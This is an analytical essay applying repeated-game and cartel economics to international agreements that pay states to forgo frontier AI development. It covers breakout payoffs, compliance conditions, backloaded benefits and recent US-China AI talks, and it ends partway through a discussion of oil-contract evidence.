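# Rising breakout payoffs in AI restraint agreements, and whether benefits can keep pace with them

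## Paying states to hold back from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some researchers argue that states should agree to stay behind that frontier, or to stop advancing it, because more capable systems could help people make biological weapons or run large cyberattacks and, in the worst case, could escape human control. A state that accepts such a limit gives up revenue and perhaps military strength, and it has to trust that its rivals are not secretly gaining both. One way to persuade a state to accept these losses is to pay it.

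A *restrained state* agrees to forgo or limit frontier development in return for benefits. A *payer*, which may be one state or a coalition and is usually at the frontier, provides those benefits for as long as the restrained state complies. *Breakout* means leaving the agreement, or secretly breaking it, to build frontier AI alone. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it describes a state's rush to build a bomb. The *breakout payoff* is the income, security and bargaining power that a state would gain from its own frontier systems, minus the cost of chips and electricity, the sanctions that might follow, and the risk of failure or discovery.

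The payer has its own reasons to share AI's benefits with other states. Clare, Manning and Dennis list several in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a longer study from the research organisation GovAI, and two of them bear on restraint. A leading state can make access to AI conditional on common rules. Sharing also makes losing an AI race less harmful, so trailing states have less reason to race.

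### What a payer could offer

Clare and colleagues sort the benefits into three groups. The payer could share the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, training programmes, datasets and know-how. It could share access to finished systems through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or export finance. Or it could share money through a portion of company profits above some threshold, a global fund, or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Most of these ideas began as ways to spread AI's gains to countries that would otherwise get them later, and they need some adjustment to work as incentives for restraint.

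Computing power is a difficult benefit to offer. A state that wants its own AI industry will value it most, but would also need it for a breakout, so offering chips can increase the temptation to break out along with the reward for restraint. Clare and colleagues raise a related worry, that sharing development resources spreads technology with military uses. A provider could partly address these problems by keeping the chips in monitored facilities, though this would make them less attractive.

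Access to models is easier for the payer to withdraw, which makes it a better enforcement tool but also makes it unwelcome. Clare and colleagues note that some arrangements would create dependencies that frontier states could use as leverage, and a government that wants technological independence will value the offer less. They also point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times and that prices for advanced models are falling quickly. A restrained state that breaks out loses only the access it could not have got elsewhere, so if the market would have supplied most of it, the offer is worth much less than its list price suggests.

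Money gives the recipient the most flexibility, though Clare and colleagues expect it to be hard to organise and doubt that it satisfies states that want a part in building the technology. Equity that a restrained state owns outright would not deter it from breaking out, because it would keep the shares afterwards. The payer would have to hold the shares in trust, with a right to cancel them, and the restrained state would have to believe that the payer would not invent a pretext for doing so.

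### Leader ahead, or leaders paused

AI restraint can mean two different arrangements. In one, the leader keeps advancing and pays other states to forgo the frontier. The leader's AI industry grows, and it can share some of that growth with them. But the restrained states fall further behind, which makes catching up more expensive and what they gave up more valuable. Each year they also become more dependent on the leader, which has less and less need for them.

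In the other arrangement, the leading powers pause together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of such a pause from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards AI smarter than humans as an extinction risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This limit is strict, since the paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, inspect how their owners use them, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, in a halt that could last decades.

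*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, centers on a shorter pause. As Semafor describes it, the United States and China would jointly stop frontier research for a couple of years.

In an agreement between the United States and China, each would mainly receive the other's restraint, and no money need change hands between them. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions where those fail. They think these states matter a good deal because, on their 2025 estimates, an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. They also concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Only the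 United States would bear that loss, and its government might well ask for something in return.

A joint pause stops the frontier from advancing, but the payoff from breaking out may keep rising. Scher and colleagues observe that better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of computation, so a model trained at the cap several years into the pause could be much more capable than one trained at the cap on the first day. A secret project would gain from the same improvements, and it could end up alone in front, whereas a state that breaks out of the first arrangement still has to catch the leader. The restrictions on research are partly meant to slow these improvements, but they are harder to verify than a count of chips.

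### Where things stand in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have not announced a bargain of this kind with each other, but they are holding talks. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China's State Council promised it in November. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, which grew out of the trade negotiations. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they had already held a first session in September.

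On November 10, Bessent set out modest aims, saying he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)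 found no detail on what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

It is unclear whether the dialogue led by He and Bessent met again before the end of November. The presidents did discuss AI, and according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a fourth meeting between the two presidents was days away.

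None of this pays anyone to hold back, though either power could have struck a private deal with a third country. American policy toward China looks like the first arrangement without the payment, since the leader advances and tries to slow its rival by denying it inputs. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the military understanding had no bearing on the competition.

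The United States licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but Bessent said in the same interview that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them because they were building their own supply. He has an interest in describing the trade that way, but if he is right, offering Beijing chips would do little to persuade it to hold back.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September and had promised some by November, but in Shenzhen he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The current talks are far from an agreement that pays states to hold back.

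### When paying is enough

No court can compel a state to keep an agreement like this, so the agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest. For the restrained state, the benefits still to come must outweigh the value of breaking out today.

Benefits that arrive later count for less. The government may not last long enough to enjoy them, and a resource in hand can be put to use in the meantime. The *discount factor*, written δ, is what a benefit one year away is worth today, as a fraction. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 due next year is worth 9 now, and the same benefit due in two years is worth 8.1. Suppose the payer provides 10 every year without end, starting today. The whole stream is worth

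10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 100.

The sum is easy to check. Call it S. Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same list without its first entry, so S − 0.9S = 10, and S = 100. (If the first payment came a year from now, the stream would be worth 90.) With B for the yearly benefit and D for the breakout payoff, the restrained state complies as long as

B / (1 − δ) ≥ D.

This is the *compliance condition* for constant payoffs. If a breakout is worth 50, in the same arbitrary units, the state stays in the agreement because the future payments are worth 100. The comparison is the same every later year, since the endless stream of remaining payments is still worth 100 and the breakout is still worth 50. An agreement that holds at signing therefore holds permanently.

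The payer has room to spare in this example. A benefit of 5 a year would just do. So would a more impatient recipient, down to δ = 0.8. But two ordinary complications use up the margin quickly:

- **Doubt about the payer.** Suppose the restrained state sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the payer stops paying for good. Each future benefit then shrinks by a further tenth a year, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the stream is worth about 53.
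- **Slow detection.** A state that breaks out in secret keeps collecting until someone notices. If that takes two years, it pockets two more payments, worth 10 and 9, and the breakout is worth 69 instead of 50.

The condition still holds with either one alone, but it fails with both, because the breakout is then worth about 68 and the stream only 53, even after discounting the two stolen payments for the same doubt.

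The condition also has to hold at every date, and a bargain that meets it at signing can fail it later. Suppose a payer offers ten yearly payments of 10 in exchange for permanent restraint. At signing, the payments are worth about 65, which is above 50. At the start of the fifth year, the six remaining payments are worth about 47, and the state does better by breaking out. The gain from breaking out hasn't changed, but the state has less to lose because it has already received four payments.

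In all these cases the breakout payoff stays at 50. With frontier AI it may rise, because a state that breaks out in three years would be seeking something more valuable than it could seek today. Suppose the payoff grows each year from 50 while the benefit stays at 10 and the stream stays at 100. How long does the restrained state keep complying, and what would the payer have to promise to prevent it from breaking out?

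## What happens to compliance when the temptation grows

If the breakout payoff grows by 20% a year and the benefits stay flat, the restrained state's reason to comply lasts a little under four years. The payoff starts at 50 and rises to 60 after one year, 72 after two, 86 after three and 104 after four. The payments still to come are worth 100 at every date. Three years in, staying is worth more than leaving, and a year later it isn't. If the payoff grows smoothly, the two are equal after 3.8 years. (The 20% is a round number for the arithmetic; measured growth rates are a separate matter.)

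### The condition with growth

The payer can raise the benefit each year too, at a rate b. Next year's payment is then B(1 + b), which is worth δ(1 + b)B today, and each later payment is worth δ(1 + b) times the one before it. The sum works as it did for constant payments, with δ(1 + b) in place of δ, so the whole stream is worth B / (1 − δ(1 + b)). After t years the benefits have grown by a factor of (1 + b)^t and the breakout payoff by (1 + g)^t, and the compliance condition becomes

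B(1 + b)^t / (1 − δ(1 + b)) ≥ D(1 + g)^t.

Here B and D are the values at signing. If g is larger than b, the right side eventually overtakes the left, however wide the margin was at the start. Solving for the date gives

T = ln[ B / (D(1 − δ(1 + b))) ] / ln[ (1 + g) / (1 + b) ].

The numerator is the log of the ratio of benefits to temptation at signing, and the denominator is the log of the factor by which that ratio shrinks each year. With flat benefits, the ratio starts at 100/50 = 2 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2 a year, so T is ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years.

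The condition's duration grows only with the logarithm of the benefit, so each doubling of the benefit adds 3.8 years, the time the breakout payoff takes to double. Doubling the benefit to 20 a year makes the stream worth 200, and the condition holds for 7.6 years. Doubling it again, to 40 a year, extends that to 11.4 years. For the condition to hold for twenty years, a flat benefit would have to be about 192 a year from the first day, 19 times the original, and for most of those years the payer would be paying far more than it needed to.

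Raising the benefit by 5% a year makes the stream worth 10 / (1 − 0.945), or about 182, and the condition lasts 9.7 years, two years longer than with a doubled flat benefit. Of the years gained over the original flat benefit, about 3.3 come from the larger value at signing and 2.6 from the slower erosion afterwards. The rising benefit also costs less than doubling, with the first ten payments totaling 126 rather than 200. How much longer a payer can make the condition last by deferring more of the benefit depends on whether the restrained state believes the later promises.

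How much time each option buys depends heavily on g:

| Growth of breakout payoff | Flat benefit of 10 | Flat benefit of 20 | Benefit of 10, rising 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 14.5 years | 27.8 years |
| 20% a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 9.7 years |
| 50% a year | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 100% a year | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The payer has a serious choice between these offers at 10% growth, but at 100% growth they all fail within about two years, which is less time than many governments need to negotiate a treaty.

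These figures also depend heavily on the payer keeping its promises. In the 5% case, 57% of the stream's value at signing comes from payments due after the tenth year. Restoring the one-in-ten chance each year that the payer stops for good lowers the effective discount factor to 0.81. The flat stream is then worth 53, so the condition fails in the first year, when the breakout payoff reaches 60. The rising stream is worth 67 and meets the condition for 2.2 years instead of 9.7.

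The formula works only if δ(1 + b) is below 1. At δ = 0.9, the benefit must therefore grow by less than 11.1% a year. Above that rate, each later benefit is worth more today than the one before it, and the sum has no finite value. In theory, a promise of such growth outweighs any temptation, but only for a state that trusts the benefits to keep growing forever.

### When growth makes restraint easier

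A growing temptation doesn't weaken compliance if the benefits grow as fast. If both grow at 5% a year, the stream of benefits is worth 182 at signing and breakout is worth 50, so the benefits cover the temptation 3.6 times over, and this ratio stays the same at every later date. With no growth, they cover it only twice. A first-year benefit of 2.75 would be enough to deter breakout, compared with 5 when neither grows. The margin is wider with growth because a state that breaks out gives up a growing stream of benefits for today's payoff.

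Economists know this result from the study of cartels, which have the same enforcement problem because no court will uphold a price-fixing deal. Each firm in a cartel can cheat by selling more than its share, and the others can punish it by going back to ordinary competition. Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, lets demand grow by a constant factor μ each period. The profits from cooperating, cheating and competing all grow by that factor, so it cancels from both sides of the condition except where it multiplies the discount factor. With n firms in the market, full cooperation holds if

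δμ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

For two firms the right side is 9/17, so in a market without growth they need a discount factor of at least about 0.53. If demand grows by 10% a period, they need only about 0.48, and faster growth lowers the threshold further. Cooperation is harder with more firms. For three, the threshold without growth is about 0.57.

In a cartel, though, the same customers supply both the reward for cooperating and the gain from cheating, so the two grow together without anyone arranging it. A restraint agreement has no such link, because technology and markets set the breakout payoff while a treaty text and a yearly budget vote set the benefit. Unless someone writes a link into the agreement, b could easily be zero.

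Growth can also attract new firms. Vasconcelos adds a third firm that can pay a fixed cost to enter once the market is large enough, and finds cases in which all three firms could cooperate fully after it enters but the original two cannot cooperate at all beforehand. A price war between the two delays the third firm's entry, and during the war each earns more than it would as one of three cooperating firms, so the war is a weak punishment. Competition authorities had reached a similar view from experience. When the European Commission blocked a merger of the British tour operators Airtours and First Choice in 1999, it listed low demand growth among the features that would help the remaining firms cooperate. A court overturned the decision in 2002, partly because it found that the market was growing strongly and that new firms could enter.

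A third AI developer could do the same to a pause between two leaders. Scher and colleagues expected one to catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the pause globally, and as frontier AI becomes more valuable, more states will find it worth the cost of entry. So this growth makes the two leaders' shared future more valuable, but also makes them less likely to have it to themselves.

### Booms that end

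A temporary surge in the temptation is a different problem. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied cartels whose demand varies randomly and independently from year to year. A firm that undercuts the others in a good year can take nearly the whole market while it is large. The punishment is the loss of future profits, which stays the same size because those profits depend on average demand. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest in booms.

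The cartel in their model still holds together, because it cuts its price when demand passes a critical level, by just enough that the gain from cheating never exceeds the punishment. Cooperation breaks down in periods of high demand only if the firms must choose between the full monopoly price and open competition. Rotemberg and Saloner thought that American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s fitted the pattern. In their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, they say they were surprised to find that cement prices moved against the business cycle, because the prevailing view was that cement cartels broke up in recessions.

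In the running example, suppose the breakout payoff jumps to 110 for one year, perhaps because a rival is distracted by a war, and then returns to 50. The benefit stream, worth 100, no longer covers the payoff in that year. One extra payment of 10 makes up the difference, and the payer can then return to the old terms. If the payoff instead grew steadily by 20% a year, the same extra payment would delay the agreement's failure by about six months.

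Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991), drop the assumption that future demand is unrelated to present demand, and let demand rise and fall in a cycle that firms can foresee. The one-time gain from cheating is still greatest at the top of the boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate during the recession, because the profits they would lose in a price war are low. At the same level of demand, the cartel can sustain a higher price when demand is rising than when it is falling. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) combines the two patterns by placing brief shocks within long phases of fast and slow growth, and treats Rotemberg and Saloner's result as applying to the shocks. In *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018), too, firms that expect a relative decline are tempted to cheat while demand is at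 its highest, so the group has to accept a lower markup to prevent cheating. Firms that expect growth can sustain a higher markup.

So the direction of change matters as well as the level. When an AI restraint agreement begins, the benefits and the temptation to break out would probably both be expected to grow. The agreement could be most at risk later, if the gains from AI level off or the payer's revenue shrinks while a breakout is still worth as much as before.

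### Waiting for a better moment

Up to now the restrained state has had two options, staying for good and leaving today. It can also stay for a while, collect the benefits, and leave later. If it means to break out at some point, putting it off by one year gets it this year's benefit plus next year's breakout payoff, discounted:

B + δ(1 + g)D, compared with D today.

When δ(1 + g) is above 1, a state does better by delaying breakout than by breaking out now, even if the benefit is zero. At δ = 0.9 and g = 20%, the product is 1.08, so each year of delay makes the breakout worth 8% more in today's terms, and the state also collects its benefit of 10.

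The compliance condition first fails in the fourth year, when breaking out at once is worth 104 and complying forever is worth 100. But breaking out a year later is worth 10 + 0.9 × 124, or 122, so the state keeps complying. Even on the day of signing, complying for four years and then breaking out is worth 102, slightly more than complying forever. When the condition fails, the benefits are no longer enough to keep the state in the agreement permanently, but the breach itself may come much later.

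The state breaks out when the breakout payoff stops growing. Suppose this happens in year 8, with the payoff at 215. A year earlier, breaking out was worth 179 and waiting was worth 203, so the state waited. Now waiting is still worth 203 (10 + 0.9 × 215), but breaking out is worth 215, so the state leaves, after eight years in which inspectors found nothing wrong. Even if the payoff were still growing, the state would leave if it expected growth of less than about 6% over the following year.

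The same thing happens more slowly when growth is modest. If the payoff grows at 5% from the start and the benefits are flat, the condition fails after 14 years, but the state does best to keep complying until the payoff passes 182, in year 27.

This makes a clean record weak evidence of future compliance. In year 7, a government that intends to leave in year 8 acts the same as one that intends to comply forever, apart from any secret preparations. While the breakout payoff is growing fast, the payments also have little effect on compliance, since the state would have waited without them. A payer could easily take the years of compliance as proof that its offer was generous enough, and reduce it just as the growth was about to end.

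All of this assumes that a late breakout yields something an early one would miss. If a state that builds frontier AI today also gets whatever its AI industry becomes worth later, waiting only loses the income in between. Waiting makes sense when the state has one good attempt and that attempt improves with time, because chips are getting cheaper, others are publishing better algorithms, or there is a more capable model to steal. These conditions fit a joint pause better than an agreement in which the leader keeps advancing, where each year of waiting may leave the state further behind.

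### A rival who might go first

A state can safely wait only if nobody else is about to break out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in means of verifying agreements, models a deal between two powers in which any defection restarts the race and the first to defect gains an advantage.

Suppose that each year a rival breaks out first with probability q, and that the state then gets nothing further, neither benefits nor a payoff from its own breakout. Waiting a year is now worth B + δ(1 − q)(1 + g)D. In year 4 of the running example, the state waits as long as it puts q below about 16%. If growth continues, this limit falls to 12% by year 8 and approaches 7% as the payoff keeps rising. The benefit of 10 becomes small relative to the breakout payoff, which leaves mainly the 8% gain from delay to offset the risk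 of losing everything.

The loser of a real AI race would probably keep something, and a smaller loss would raise these thresholds. But the rival is making the same calculation, and each government's nervousness raises the other's estimate of q. In the extreme case, two restrained states are in identical positions and both are certain that growth will end in year 8, so each expects the other to break out that year. If they break out together and split the prize, each gets 107. In year 7, waiting is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 107, or about 107 again, while breaking out alone is worth 179, and both would rather break out then. The same reasoning applies to year 6 and every earlier year back to signing, when breaking out alone is worth 50 and waiting a year to share the prize is worth 37, so neither has a reason to sign.

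Real governments benefit from not knowing the date, because the argument needs a definite final year to start from. The argument also weakens if the other side can detect a breakout early and respond. But the time available to respond may be shrinking. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 during a two-year pause. The 2025 chip study is more hopeful. It suggests that an agreement based on verification may look less stable because states can leave it suddenly, but that the advantage of leaving first may be smaller.

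### What is proved about games that change

Most theorems about repeated cooperation assume that the payoffs and the discount factor are the same in every period. The best known, the *folk theorems*, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its *reservation payoff*, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Much less is guaranteed when the payoffs or the discount factor change over time.

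Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which a small difference in temptation determines whether cooperation is possible. Two players each get 2 a period if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets x, and the other loses 3. The discount factor starts near 1 and declines toward one half. If x is 5, the players never cooperate, however slowly the discount factor declines and however patient they are in the early years. If x is 4 and the decline is slow enough, the full folk theorem holds, so the players can sustain cooperation.

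Cooperation can withstand a temptation of 4 but not 5 because, once the discount factor is close to one half, permanent cooperation is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4. With x at 5, there must come a date after which nobody cooperates. In the last cooperative period there is then no future reward to protect, so cooperation fails there too, then in the period before, and so on back through the early years.

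A growing temptation works like a shrinking discount factor, because dividing every payoff by the current size of the temptation makes the temptation constant and the benefits shrink over time. Cooperation is somewhat more robust in a restraint bargain than in Benoît and Krishna's game, though, because the payer can reward each year's compliance as it happens. The state therefore has a reason to stay this year even if both sides know it will eventually leave.

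They split a long game into a main phase and an *end-game*. Their main theorem shows that if the end-game contains a large enough threat against every player, patient players can sustain nearly any reasonable outcome throughout the main phase. The game's total length matters much less than whether players still have something to lose at the end. A bonus held back until the last period is enough in many games, and deferred payments work on the same principle.

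But an agreement that is self-enforcing at signing and in the long run can still fail in between. Suppose the state receives the benefit that rises by 5% a year, and the breakout payoff grows by 20% a year for twelve years and then stays at 446. At signing, the benefits are worth 182 and the breakout payoff is 50. From year 10 to year 18, the breakout payoff exceeds the value of the benefits. From year 19 onward, the benefits are worth more than 446, and the agreement is self-enforcing again for good. A payer that checked only the first year and the distant future would miss the years in which the agreement fails, and the state would leave in year 12, when the payoff stops growing.

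Benoît and Krishna also report a 1995 result by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which the chance of another round falls toward zero. If each player has a finite number of moves and the one-off game has only one equilibrium, no cooperation survives at any date. If the players can cooperate by degrees, some cooperation can survive, provided the chance of continuing doesn't fall too quickly. The sum of 2^(−t) × ln δ_t over all rounds must be finite, where δ_t is the chance that round t takes place once the previous one has. This condition holds even if that chance halves every round.

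This is because small amounts of cooperation need little future reward to sustain them. Near the non-cooperative outcome, if both players cooperate by a small amount x, each gains roughly in proportion to x, but the extra profit from cheating is roughly proportional to x². Leaving out the constants, if next year's cooperation will be 0.01 and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that next year happens, the expected reward is 0.0001. That is enough to sustain cooperation of 0.01 today, because the extra profit from cheating is also 0.0001.

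For AI, this favours adjustable limits over all-or-nothing ones. Under a complete ban on frontier development, a state can only comply or break out. The parties to a cap on training computation could raise it in small steps as the temptation to break out grew, much as the cartel in Rotemberg and Saloner's model lowers its price in a boom. They would keep some of the restraint, but what they gave up might matter most for safety.

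## The case for promising more later

A payer that wants to keep the limits tight can delay its payments instead. Suppose it postpones a payment of 10 from this year to next and adds interest, making it 11.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the restrained state values the two offers equally, and they cost the payer the same. Next year, though, the state will still have 11.1 to lose by leaving, whereas under the old terms it would already have the money. Economists call this *backloading*, which means placing most of the benefits late in an agreement so that a state that leaves early forfeits them.

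### Investing where the host can take everything

The best-known model, from Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), describes a company that invests each year in a foreign country whose government can seize the output. No court can make a sovereign government give it back. If there were only one year, the government would take everything, and a company that expected this would not invest. With no final year, the company can threaten to leave for good, so the government has to weigh this year's output against its share of future output.

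Under the agreement that is best for the company, investment starts below the efficient level, the one that maximises the two sides' joint profit, and rises over time, in some cases reaching it. In the working paper that preceded the article, Thomas and Worrall (1990) show that a government indifferent to risk receives nothing until just before investment peaks. The company protects itself by investing little at first, which leaves little to seize, and by deferring the government's share. As the deferred payments get closer, the government has more to lose each year, so the company can safely invest more.

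Some numbers show what the delay is worth. Suppose an investment of I produces output worth 2√I, which makes 1 the efficient yearly investment and 1 the yearly profit. If the company has to offer the same terms every year, it does best by investing 0.81 and paying the government 0.18, and its profits are worth 8.1 in total. If it can vary the terms, it invests 0.41 in the first year, then 0.51, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.95, and reaches 1 in the sixth. It pays the government nothing for five years and about 0.22 a year after that, and its profits are worth 8.5. In each of the first five years, the output is worth exactly as much as the payments still to come, so the government never gains by seizing it. (The government gets less from the deferred version, 1.3 against 1.8, because the company sets the terms here.)

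When output varies from year to year, a good year brings a bigger temptation, and the company responds by promising more for the future. Thomas and Worrall find that this promise rises after some good years and stays the same after others, but never falls. If a payer responded to a sudden jump in the value of AI this way, it would still owe the larger promise after the jump had passed.

The company's threat to leave for good after a seizure is hard to believe, because both sides would gain by starting again. Thomas and Worrall therefore also solve a version in which the company returns on the terms it likes best. Payments and investment follow the same rising path, but the parties must be more patient for the agreement to hold. In their example, efficient investment requires a discount factor of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. A payer in an AI restraint agreement has the same problem if it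 would offer a new deal to a state that had broken out.

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described an *obsolescing bargain*, in which a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has sunk money into a host country. Thomas and Worrall find a similar shift even without sunk investment, because the company's expected future returns decline as its promises fall due. The pattern may not hold in every industry. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that in Mexican car manufacturing, power moved towards the foreign firms as local businesses came to depend on them and lobbied for them. If a restrained state's companies ran on the payer's AI models, they could form a similar lobby, which would help hold the agreement together.

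Only part of this applies to AI restraint. The company decides how much there is to seize, but a payer can't keep frontier AI from becoming valuable. The payer can control how many chips it shares, though, and the model suggests starting with a small supply and increasing it as the state comes to have more to lose.

### Where efficient agreements end up

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, shows that the drift is much more general. His model has a principal, here the payer, and an agent, here the restrained state. The principal has to honour the current year's deal, including any payment it contains, but can refuse to make another one next year. The agent can break the current deal at any time and take whatever it can get outside it, which here is the breakout payoff.

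An agreement is self-enforcing in this model if, at every date, the agent does at least as well by complying as by breaking the deal, and the principal expects not to lose from the rest of the relationship. A self-enforcing agreement is efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

Ray proves that every efficient agreement reaches, after a finite number of years, the phase that is best for the agent. If the two sides can transfer value to each other one for one, the terms of this final phase are the same every year and don't depend on who had more bargaining power at the start. A strong principal gets a long opening phase in which the agent receives as little as the rules allow, while an agent with all the bargaining power goes straight to the final phase, with no backloading.

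The proof uses the postponed payment from the arithmetic at the start of this section. Suppose the principal could always expect to gain from the rest of the relationship. Then it could cut the agent's pay slightly today and return the money later with interest. Neither side would lose, and until the money was returned the agent would have more to lose by cheating, so the principal could ask for more effort or trust it with a larger loan. Both would come out ahead, so the original agreement wasn't efficient. The same argument applies until the principal has no future gain left to promise, when the agent is getting all it can.

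Delaying payment can be costly if the agent badly needs the money now. Ray addresses this by comparing a small transfer's value to the agent with its cost to the principal. Over the course of an efficient agreement, the ratio of value to cost can't rise, since otherwise the parties could gain from further delay, and it eventually settles near a limit. From then on, the loss from postponing a small payment is negligible compared with the gain in incentives.

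In his model, backloading has no special advantage if the agent would comply anyway, as a very patient one might. Backloading also disappears if the principal can replace the agent at no cost, because the principal would do so as soon as the terms turned against it. Replacement is a smaller worry in a restraint agreement, because the payer wants one particular state's restraint and can't get it from another.

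Repeated bargaining is more of a problem. Ray concedes that if the two sides renegotiate every year with the same bargaining power, the terms never drift in the agent's favour. A payer whose legislature votes on the money each year is close to that situation. Ray also notes a separate reason to reward an agent early if it is less patient than the principal, and he leaves open which effect would be stronger.

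### A schedule for a temptation that levels off

Suppose the breakout payoff starts at 50, grows by 20% a year and levels off in year 6 at about 149. A flat benefit of 14.9 a year, starting at signing, is always worth 149, so the restrained state never gains by leaving. The payer could also pay nothing until year 6 and 14.9 a year from then on. This second schedule holds too:

| Year | Breakout payoff | Remaining benefits, 14.9 a year from signing | Remaining benefits, 14.9 a year from year 6 |
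|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 149 | 79 |
| 1 | 60 | 149 | 88 |
| 2 | 72 | 149 | 98 |
| 3 | 86 | 149 | 109 |
| 4 | 104 | 149 | 121 |
| 5 | 124 | 149 | 134 |
| 6 and after | 149 | 149 | 149 |

At signing, the flat schedule costs the payer 149 in present value and the deferred one costs 79. The difference of 70 is the value of the payments in years 0 to 5. The state would keep those payments even if it broke out in year 6, so they don't deter a breakout then.

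No schedule that holds permanently can cost less than 79. The state can always plan to wait and break out in year t. Even if it receives nothing in the meantime, that plan is worth δ^t × D_t at signing, where D_t is the breakout payoff in year t. This value rises from 50 for breaking out at signing to 79 for breaking out in year 6, and falls for later years. The payer therefore has to promise at least as much as the best future breakout is worth, so a promise worth 60 would fail even though breaking out today is worth only 50.

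If the breakout payoff grows by less than about 11% a year, breaking out is worth more now than later, so today's payoff sets the minimum cost of the benefits. At 5% growth, a benefit that starts at 2.75 and grows at the same rate costs 50 in present value, just enough to deter breakout. The payer could instead skip the first six payments and start at 5.2 in year 6, again rising by 5% a year. This would still cost 50, but from year 6 onwards the remaining benefits would be worth 40% more than the breakout payoff.

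All this depends on the growth ending. The longer it lasts, the more the payer has to promise:

| Year in which growth ends | Benefit needed each year from then on | Present value at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.9 | 79 |
| 10 | 31 | 108 |
| 20 | 192 | 233 |
| 30 | 1,187 | 503 |

If 20% growth never ended, no finite promise would be enough, because breaking out at some later date would always be worth more. The payer also has to choose the amount without knowing when growth will end. If it promises 14.9 a year from year 6 and growth continues to year 8, the state collects two payments and then breaks out for a payoff of 215.

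Restraint also costs more when the state is less patient than the payer. Suppose the payer's discount factor is 0.9 and the state's is 0.8. Holding the state from year 6 onward then takes 29.9 a year, but at signing those deferred payments are worth only 39 to the state, so it would break out at once for 50. To prevent this, the payer must add small payments in the early years, rising from 2 to 5. The total cost is then about 173, more than double what it would be if the state were as patient as the payer.

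### What oil companies did when military protection ended

The best evidence on backloading between companies and governments comes from oil and gas. For decades, American, British and French companies could count on their home governments to defend their contracts by force. After Iran nationalised its oil industry, for example, the United States and Britain backed the 1953 coup against its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, date the end of this protection to 1967, when military interventions by the three powers fell from about 2.4 a year to 1. Expropriations across all industries rose from around 15 a year to 40. If the theory is right, these companies should then have started backloading in countries where domestic institutions couldn't protect them.

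The January 2026 draft covers 7,450 oil and gas fields that began producing between 1960 and 1999 in 75 countries, operated by 144 companies based in rich countries. The economists measured how long each field took to produce 66% of its first 35 years' output. They compared fields in countries with weak and strong limits on executive power, before and after the change. They also used companies from other rich countries as a comparison, since those had never had the same protection.

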